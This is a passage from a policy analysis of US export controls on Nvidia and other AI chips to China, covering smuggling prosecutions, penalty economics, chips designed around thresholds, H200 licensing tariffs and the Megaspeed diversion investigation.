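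If the account is right, the manufacturer checked on its customer, and a senior executive helped defeat the check. A physical audit works only if the inspector can tell a working server from a replica. A signed reply from the chip itself would have been much harder to fake, which is probably the best practical argument for attestation in any of these cases.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the company has received a grand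 jury subpoena and the court has moved Liaw's trial to March 2027.

### When a forbidden sale pays

Suppose a seller makes a forbidden sale at a gross margin *m*, and the penalty is *k* times the value of the sale. The seller earns the margin for certain and pays the penalty with probability *p*, the chance of being caught. On average the sale makes money when

*m* > *p* × *k*, or *p* < *m* / *k*

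Nvidia's margin is about 75 percent and the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the sale, so an illegal sale has an expected profit if the chance of being caught is below 37.5 percent (0.75 / 2). For a server maker with a 9 percent margin, the threshold is only 4.5 percent. The same law therefore deters server makers far more than chip designers.

BIS often settles for less than the maximum. Bosch, the German engineering group, agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million for supplying Huawei with $72 million of sensors and software (Morales 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). For each settlement, the table applies the penalty-to-sales ratio to the two margins, neither of which is the offender's own.

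| Case | Illegal sales ($m) | Penalty ($m) | Penalty / sales | Threshold at 75% margin | Threshold at 9% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 1,105 | 300 | 0.27 | Always pays | 33% |
| Cadence | 45 | 140 | 3.1 | 24% | 3% |
| Applied Materials | 126 | 252 | 2.0 | 37.5% | 4.5% |
| Bosch | 72 | 36 | 0.5 | Always pays | 18% |
| Exyte | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.54 | Always pays | 17% |

"Always pays" means the seller would profit even if it were certain to be caught. If fined at the same rate as Seagate, a company with Nvidia's margin could pay the fine and keep nearly two-thirds of its gross profit on the prohibited sales. Cadence paid more than twice the value of its prohibited sales because prosecutors added a criminal fine and forfeiture to the civil penalty.

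Seagate itself earned much less than 75 percent. BIS said that the penalty was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit on the sales, so the profit was below $150 million and the threshold below 50 percent. At the statutory maximum of about $2.2 billion, the threshold would have been under 7 percent. The settlement looks milder given that net profit is what remains after deducting a share of overheads that Seagate would have paid anyway, so the extra profit from selling to Huawei was probably higher. The payment terms also make it look milder. AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei* reports that the company could pay $15 million a quarter over five years, which at 5 percent interest was worth about $261 million on the day of the announcement.

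For rules that depend on the seller's knowledge, *p* is the chance that investigators trace the sale multiplied by the chance that they can show the seller had reason to know. If each chance is 50 percent, *p* is 25 percent, and a seller with Nvidia's margin still profits on average from not asking questions.

The formula can also make crime look more attractive than it is, because it treats each sale separately. Suppose a seller makes 20 forbidden shipments, each with a 5 percent chance of being traced, and tracing one exposes them all. The chance that at least one is traced is 64 percent.

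This calculation also assumes the goods would otherwise go unsold, which is not true in a shortage. If a smuggler pays 20 percent extra during a shortage, the seller gains 0.2 of the normal price and risks a fine of 2.4 times that price, so the sale is profitable on average only if the chance of a fine is below about 8 percent. A chip designer with more orders than chips therefore has little financial reason to supply smugglers knowingly, though it may still not bother to check whether its customers are smugglers.

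A company that finds an old violation in its files and reports it would pay a fine of about 54 percent of the sale's value if it received the same terms as Exyte. If it stays quiet, it risks a fine of twice the sale's value. Counting only civil fines, reporting is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is above about 27 percent.

Prosecutors can influence whether companies come forward and cooperate. Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that Bosch, after cooperating, was the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy. Cadence, which cooperated only partly and had not come forward, received a criminal fine 20 percent below the maximum.

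### What the fine leaves out

The largest penalty that fines leave out is prison, which individuals face rather than companies. Each defendant in the server case faced up to 20 years on the main charge alone. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, over AI servers sent to China. The threat of prison matters because the person who decides to make an illegal sale is often an employee on commission, who gets part of the gain and pays none of the company's fine. At Applied Materials, the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work there.

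The heaviest sanction on a company is a **denial order**, which bars it from dealing in goods covered by American export controls. BIS gave Seagate a five-year order but suspended it, so it would take effect only if Seagate broke the terms of its settlement. An order in force could put a chip designer or server maker out of business. The threat is therefore frightening to a mid-sized distributor, but it is less believable against Nvidia because the government's own supercomputers depend on the company.

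Audits take staff time and bring outsiders into the company's records. Share prices can also fall. Rosen Law Firm says that Seagate's shares dropped 3.88 percent during trading on the day after the fine was announced. Rosen represents shareholders who sue companies, so it has an interest in blaming the fine, and one day's fall is weak evidence.

### Whether fines are a cost of doing business

The Commerce Department has a small budget for catching violators. Its head of export enforcement, David Peters, told Congress in February 2026 that enforcement had $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to Lokmat Times. That had to cover every kind of export that BIS controls, and Nvidia now takes in as much revenue in less than two hours. Enforcement brought in $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution that year. Cadence probably accounted for about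 half of the total, so whether enforcement looks tough in a given year depends largely on a single large case.

Peters testified that the fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" and pointed out that the law on military exports allows about $1.2 million per violation (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). A bill introduced by Congressman Keith Self would raise the fixed sum to $1.2 million and the multiple from two to four (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025). A House committee approved the change by 44 votes to none in April 2026 (Congress Docket, 2025), and a Senate version followed in June.

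The maximum fine grows with the sale, so a supplier that illegally sold $2.5 billion of servers could owe $5 billion. This makes it misleading to compare fines with a company's total profits, as critics who call fines a cost of doing business sometimes do. Seagate's record penalty, for example, equals about eight hours of Nvidia's current gross profit. The critics have a stronger case with settlements such as Seagate's and Bosch's, where the penalty was half the value of the sales or less.

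The bill would double the maximum penalty to four times the value of the sale. At that maximum, a seller with a 75 percent margin should expect to lose money on an illegal sale if the chance of being caught is above about 19 percent, down from 37.5 percent now. If the real chance were 5 percent, the penalty would have to be 15 times the value of the sale to cancel the expected profit. Nobody can measure the real chance well, because undetected sales can't be counted. But doubling that chance deters as much as doubling the fine, and location checks might do so for far less money than inspecting warehouses across Southeast Asia.

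Higher fines also do little to prevent violations by companies that misread the rules, as Exyte and Applied Materials apparently did. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Large chip designers can hire lawyers to make up for the reduced guidance, but small distributors and new cloud companies, which are closest to the customers BIS worries about, often can't.

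## The Chinese market and the chips designed for it

Market access (M) has influenced what Nvidia accepts more than fines have. Before the export controls, China typically accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. To keep selling there, Nvidia has made slower versions of its chips, written off billions of dollars of inventory and agreed to give the US government a share of the proceeds. It has also lost Chinese business while Beijing suspected that its chips contained trackers.

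### Designing to the limit

The October 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it met two thresholds at once. One was for computing power, which officials now measure as **total processing performance (TPP)**, the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The other was for how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips.

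Nvidia's H100 exceeded both thresholds. For China, it made the H800, which did AI arithmetic just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the threshold of 600. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower connections did not stop Chinese companies from building strong models.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange threshold and set tighter limits on TPP and on TPP per square millimetre of chip. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. But the new limits did not cover memory speed, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does. Memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model for users, so the H20 was still well suited to that job.

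| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Data exchange with other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Status in US rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4,000 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

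Each time, Nvidia reduced only the specifications that the rule measured. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if companies redesigned a chip around a threshold, she would control it "the very next day". The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, when officials in the next administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip.

Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect. It then took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments. AMD took a charge of about $800 million on the MI308, its own chip for China. A chip made for one market loses much of its value when that market closes, so a supplier that designs a chip to meet a threshold risks such a loss if the government changes the threshold.

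### Paying for permission

In the summer of 2025 the administration said it would license the H20 again, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation to implement the agreement, Fortune (2025) reported. She thought Nvidia might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if the political problems were resolved. Actual H20 sales were about $50 million, according to a summary of the next earnings call by VectorShift, an AI software company, and 15 percent of that would be about $7.5 million.

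In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance, and that the government would take a larger cut, 25 percent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control law forbids fees "in connection with" licence applications, so the administration collects the money as an import tariff. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, incur the tariff on arrival and then go on to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

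The Research Service considers it debatable whether any of this is lawful. The tariff law lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security, and these chips would probably not enter the country if the government didn't require the review.

The licences also come with conditions, set out in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The seller must certify that the computing power it exports to China is less than half of what it ships to American customers, and that no American order will be delayed. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

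The seller must also vet its customers. It has to describe the physical security at the site, submit the customer's procedures for keeping unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, and identify the customer's users in China and seven other places and those users' owners. This is much more than Nvidia usually knows about the companies that rent its chips.

Nvidia accepted these terms because its access to the Chinese market depended on them, and it could afford them. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, which roughly matches Nvidia's gross margin, Nvidia still keeps $50 after paying the whole $25 tariff. In a shortage, though, it could sell a similar chip elsewhere and keep $75, so the licensed sales make most sense for chips that other buyers don't want or as a way to keep Chinese customers for later.

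### How many H200s Nvidia has sold

Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February 2026, David Peters of the Commerce Department told a House committee that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). This was partly because of the Chinese government. In January, Mayer Brown noted reports that Chinese customs had stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told domestic companies not to buy them unless necessary. The US licensed more buyers over the following months, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still found negligible deliveries in July.

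The first Nvidia H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence covers up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

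Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter to October 2026. On 17 November Kress, who was running the company between Huang's resignation and return that month, told investors that the shipments had ended, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). By early December, with Huang back, Nvidia had not resumed sales.

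H200 sales to date therefore come to about $2.4 billion, nearly all in one quarter, and equal 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue for that quarter. Nvidia's risk warnings about China are thus more about sales it hopes to gain than sales it could still lose.

### The summons over the H20

On 31 July 2025, soon after the US government had agreed to license the H20 again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called serious security risks in the chip and to submit evidence. The regulator cited calls by American legislators for location tracking in exported chips, a reference to the proposed Chip Security Act. It also claimed that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator did not publish any technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

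Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial that also opposed American proposals for kill switches, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Reber was addressing both Washington and Beijing, which wanted different assurances. Firmer promises to China that Nvidia could not control a chip after sale made it harder for the company to offer American officials that control.

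In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that a Chinese regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

The accusation can deter a buyer who thinks it is probably false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Chinese cloud company would gain $200 million by building a cluster with Nvidia's chips rather than Huawei's, and would lose $2 billion if someone switched the cluster off. It should choose Huawei if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 10 percent. Nvidia's denial can't bring the buyer's estimate to zero, because the buyer can't inspect every circuit and line of firmware. The buyer also has to consider what its own government will do if it ignores the warning.

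The suspicion probably explains only part of the lost sales. Kress's estimate suggests that Nvidia missed $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 orders in the quarter after the summons, and the company blamed competition in China as well as politics. After its security complaint about the H20, Beijing also obstructed the H200 in early 2026, then let some in without publicly resolving that complaint. Beijing seems to be rationing imports more to protect domestic chipmakers than because it is worried about trackers. If so, removing any tracking function would not win back much of the market, and Nvidia's warning that location checks would reduce its Chinese sales is now less persuasive. The American testing requirement can't have helped sales either, since buyers who fear tampering are unlikely to want their chips sent through an American laboratory.

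### Whether sales keep China dependent

Huang argues that selling to China serves American interests as well as Nvidia's. He says Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips come to depend on its software, while a ban gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," Huang told investors in 2025, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). ABC also notes the financial motive, since Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

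Critics reply that selling the chips strengthens a rival now, while the dependence it is meant to create may never develop. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January 2026 that private Chinese companies were buying chips for uses that would help China's military. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Amodei also has a commercial interest, because Chinese developers compete with Anthropic.

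If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, Nvidia's sales to China may add to the country's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. For example, if Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power and Huawei can produce only 40, Nvidia could sell them up to 60 without taking any sales from Huawei. If Nvidia sold 50, China would have 90 units instead of 40. Huang could answer that software matters more than unit sales, since developers working on those 50 units would be improving programs for Nvidia's system and not Huawei's. That may be true, but China would immediately have more than twice as much computing power.

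Beijing's conduct supports both sides of the debate over selling chips to China. It has discouraged purchases even when Washington allowed them, so American export restrictions are not what made it want its own chip industry. But it would have little reason to discourage purchases unless it thought Nvidia's presence harmed Huawei. Arguing publicly that sales keep China dependent on American technology can also discourage purchases. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found such remarks insulting and that this contributed to the pressure on companies to avoid the H20.

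Nobody has settled whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it had access to American ones. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced that April, would order the Commerce Department to determine this.

### The suppliers who wanted a restriction

Other hardware suppliers do not share all of Nvidia's interests. The GAIN AI Act, which senators attached to their version of the defence bill in 2025, would have made chip companies fill American orders before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the Act in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision* as giving US companies the first option to buy.

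This right is valuable to cloud companies that can't get enough chips, and it also holds back Chinese cloud companies that compete with them abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that people at Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they did too. Both companies mostly keep the chips they design in their own data centres, so they would have lost few sales under the bill.

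Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide. It lobbied against the bill with White House backing, and Congress left the measure out of the final defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, the measure's sponsor, told Huang at a hearing in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it.

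Nvidia's victory was only partial. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, claims that the H200 rule adopted the bill's core principles, and the rule does require sellers to certify that American customers won't have to wait. Nvidia fought priority for American buyers as a law, then about a month later accepted a version of it as a condition of selling the H200. The rule gave Nvidia access to a market, while the bill would only have reduced its access.

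### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban

Senator Elizabeth Warren co-leads Banks's next bill. As introduced, it would require officials to deny every licence to sell data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more to companies based in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to their foreign subsidiaries. That limit would cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips but not the H200.

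The bill also addresses new chips designed to fit within export limits, as the H20 was. For a chip first marketed after 1 January 2026, the ban would begin at a TPP of 4,800, or lower if the chip packs its computing power densely. Nvidia therefore could not design a new chip with a TPP of 20,900 and legally sell it to China.

For less powerful chips, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress each proposed licence 30 days in advance. It would also have to certify that the sale had "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to keep the buyer from helping its country's military or intelligence services. Paperwork alone seems unlikely to satisfy that requirement, so the clause might have given chipmakers a strong commercial reason to develop on-chip controls.

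American cloud companies would do better, because those that met standards for security, customer vetting and annual audits could move chips to their own data centres in most foreign countries without a licence, as long as they kept most of their computing power in the United States. Restrictive bills rarely reward suppliers for vetting in this way.

The version in the defence bill is milder. It would keep the ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months. Banks's office lists certifications on American supply, existing limits on users and remote access, but does not mention enforceable mechanisms. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported in September that both chipmakers were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them. Faisal says this was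 the last approval the measures needed to join the package, which Congress had not yet voted on.

An 18-month ban would cost Nvidia little at first, because the administration already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China. But Nvidia would lose the chance that the president changes his mind, as he did over the H20 and then the H200.

### A regulator with a share of the sales

Warren told the December hearing that Huang and "his friends in the Trump administration" stood to make a lot of money from the sales, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The government as a whole has a financial stake in them. A 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would raise up to $600 million, about seven times what the Commerce Department spent on all export enforcement in fiscal 2025. Congress's 2026 budget set aside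 at least $10 million to enforce the rules on who may use advanced chips and for what.

Still, $600 million is a tiny part of federal revenue, and tariffs go to the Treasury rather than to the officials who review licences. A tariff on legal sales can even give the government an added reason to stop smuggling, because smugglers don't pay it.

Officials have more reason to be lenient with licensed buyers. If investigators suspected that a licensed company was letting the Chinese military use its H200s, revoking the licence would end the tariff payments and embarrass a president who had announced the deal himself. Officials face the same incentives before a sale, when they decide whether the buyer's vetting procedures are good enough. There is no public evidence that the tariff has made them lenient in either situation, but there has been only one quarter of significant sales, so there are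 few decisions to judge by.

The companies are unlikely to object to the tariff. The Congressional Research Service points out that a chipmaker that won a lawsuit against it might lose its export licences as a result, and it is uncertain who else would have the legal right to sue. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but only to see company records. That leaves Congress as the main check, and the 30-day notice in the AI OVERWATCH Act would at least let congressional committees examine a buyer before the chips ship.

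## Megaspeed and the chipmaker's knowledge of its customers

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that rents out AI chips. In less than three years it became the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and American prosecutors now allege that some of the hardware bought for it went to China. Nvidia says it complied with the rules and did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. The strength of that defence depends on what Nvidia could have found out and how difficult that would have been.

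### Who owned and ran it

Megaspeed grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. Tom's Hardware reports that 7Road set up an offshore entity in Singapore with financial backing from the Chinese government, and that Megaspeed was formed in 2023. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule adding it lists "7Road International" as an alias of two Megaspeed companies.

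CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, as Megaspeed's controlling shareholder. Her formal role is less clear. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that prosecutors refer to an "Owner-1" who stepped down as managing director in November 2023 but kept a leadership role. Owner-1's corporate history matches Huang's, according to the article. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) describes her as the chief executive in June 2025. A seller that checked only the list of directors might not have learned that she was in charge.

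A company with its headquarters or parent in China needs a licence for advanced chips even if it keeps them elsewhere. Investigators are therefore asking whether Megaspeed is Chinese in practice, as well as whether it sent chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that Nvidia denied in October 2025 that Megaspeed had any ties to China.

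### What it bought and who paid

Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025, which Reuters reviewed, list about $13.3 billion in deals. The Straits Times published Reuters' breakdown in *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The total doesn't reliably show how much Megaspeed bought, because its 110 entries include deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, some of them between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries.

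The largest hardware orders went through Aivres Systems, a Californian supplier with ownership links to Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server maker. The table groups six of these orders. The chip counts are estimates that assume eight chips per server and 72 per GB300 "module", because a module at that price must be a full rack.

| Ordered from Aivres | Units | Cost ($m) | Cost per unit | Chips (estimate) |
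|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 racks, with extra components | 249 | 940 | $3.8 million | 18,000 |
| H100 servers | 3,450 | 843 | $244,000 | 28,000 |
| H200 servers | 3,066 | 746 | $243,000 | 25,000 |
| **Total** | | **2,529** | | **about 70,000** |

Megaspeed could hardly have paid for this out of its own funds. Bloomberg found that its Nvidia imports were worth many thousands of times its cash on hand, according to Thairath Online's account of the investigation. Much of the money may have come from the Chinese internet company Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, rented computing from Megaspeed. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per unit, or roughly 90 percent of what a GB300 rack cost Megaspeed. Another Apex agreement covers 2,248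 modules, the same as the number of servers in one of the H200 orders. It looks as though Megaspeed was buying specific machines for a specific Chinese customer, though the match could be a coincidence.

None of this shows smuggling. Chinese companies could generally rent chips legally if the chips stayed in a data centre abroad, and Apex's contracts were for such rentals. But the orders show how many steps separated Nvidia from the user. Nvidia's chips went to Aivres, which sold servers to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and Megaspeed rented computing to Apex.

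### The warnings

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. The first contact with Nvidia listed in the official timeline was in May 2025, when investigators asked the company for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

By then there had been public warnings about the route, though not about the company. Fortune (2025) reported in March 2025 on a Singaporean fraud inquiry into servers that had gone to Malaysia and probably contained Nvidia chips. The minister responsible, K. Shanmugam, said the authorities did not know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere.

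*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* quotes Jensen Huang as saying in May 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Huang added that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes and that buyers monitor themselves carefully. The official timeline doesn't give the day of the records request, so he may have spoken before it arrived.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. It says this was voluntary, because Megaspeed was not yet on the Entity List and BIS had not sent an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) points out that this defence shifts attention to the Commerce Department. If officials had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 and never told Nvidia to stop, they share the blame for whatever Megaspeed received in the meantime.

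Nvidia's block on sales to Megaspeed may have achieved little. According to Megaspeed's records, the $804 million main order for GB300 racks dates from July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Reuters could not establish whether Aivres delivered the racks. Blocking one company also does little if the buyer can order through another. According to Farrell, prosecutors allege that Wally Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder already facing trial, told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers, some containing Blackwell chips, through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed.

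The Commerce Department restricted Megaspeed and six related companies and subsidiaries, including Apex, on 23 November 2026. BIS agents had inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang 17 months earlier. According to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026), the companies now need a licence for anything covered by American export rules, and officials will normally refuse it.

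### What Nvidia's visitors saw

Nvidia also sent people to inspect Megaspeed's data centres. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that these inspections led to the block, because Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Bloomberg's figures suggest why the visits might have raised doubts. Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, and Nvidia's visitors had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). The difference doesn't measure how many chips are missing, since the import figure includes other models and visitors see only the rooms the host opens. But it does show the weakness of visits by invitation. The seller learns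 only what is in some of the buildings on one day, and in the Super Micro case the alleged smugglers had filled a warehouse with replicas for such a visit.

But by June 2025, Nvidia had learned enough to stop selling to Megaspeed. Four months after halting sales, it was still publicly defending Megaspeed as a legitimate business.

### Nvidia's defence and the senators' charges

On 1 December 2026, two House committees questioned Huang in private for 11 hours, and the Senate hearing followed two days later. Huang told the senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", reversing the May 2025 denial, but still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He said diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the level of Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme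 involving Megaspeed*).

Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors about diversion. Huang replied that he had not lied, because he had believed that Megaspeed was not sending chips to China. Warren also asked whether Nvidia's licence applications had understated the risk that China's military would use its chips. Huang said Nvidia had argued that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. Tim Scott, the Republican chair, wanted to establish "who knew what and when they knew it", according to Hendrix's transcript. Scott has also told the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed and asked for a list of its "is informed" letters. If any of those letters concerned Megaspeed, it would badly damage Nvidia's account.

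Huang said in his prepared statement that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them. That could be true whether Nvidia investigates every buyer or none. The House Republicans' summary of the private interview makes the second possibility harder to dismiss. According to Gioino's account of the summary, Huang did not know or could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, how many chips it had sold to the company or why it had stopped. Megaspeed was the biggest buyer in its region, so Huang had more reason to know these details than he would for most customers.

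In November, 15 national security and AI policy specialists wrote to the Justice Department asking it to investigate whether Nvidia had "deliberately blinded itself" to violations. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for tighter chip controls, organised the letter. The letter's wording resembles the legal test for wilful blindness.

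So far the Justice Department has not accused Nvidia of anything. Attorney General Todd Blanche said prosecutors had found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Huang, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026), which adds that Nvidia has received a subpoena. The investigation is still open, and Blanche's statement about crimes doesn't rule out civil penalties.

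If a chief executive has a personal interest in a customer, any employee with doubts about that customer ultimately works for someone with a reason to dismiss them. A check on the customer is then independent only if the people doing it can go over the chief executive's head, for instance to the board.

### What nobody has proved

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling in court for the first time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses Liaw, Steven Chang and a new defendant, the Chinese electronics executive Shuwei "Sam" Shao, of diverting servers to China, partly for Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly paid for servers, arranged their shipment and used other companies to hide who had ordered them. The department describes Shao and Chang as fugitives,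 according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang. Liaw's trial may test at least some of these allegations next year.

The other evidence is less conclusive than the sums involved suggest. Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* that Megaspeed's records do not show who ultimately used the computing power, whether Chinese companies used it remotely, or that any hardware reached China. The Entity List rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Liang (2026) reports in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* that Alibaba calls the listing of Apex erroneous and says it will "seek all legal avenues" to defend itself. Singapore has not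 finished its own investigation.

### How many chips reach China illegally

The most careful public estimate, published by the think tank CNAS in 2025, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS had to extrapolate from reported cases and other public evidence. The same year, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to find that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months.

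Court cases give a rough lower bound on the number of smuggled chips. Bloomberg's figures for Megaspeed imply about $34,000 per chip. At that price, the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 held about 15,000 chips, and the full $2.5 billion in the original Super Micro case would be about 74,000. These counts depend on allegations and leave out schemes that investigators haven't found. If CNAS's median estimate is right, the chips smuggled in 2024 were worth about $4.7 billion, nearly twice what Nvidia has earned from licensed H200 sales to China.

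Nvidia's accounts could not have narrowed the range. In fiscal 2025, the company billed at least $21 billion more to Singapore than it shipped there. Nvidia accurately stated in its filing that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere", but gave investors no information about where.

### What vetting would have caught, and what it would have cost

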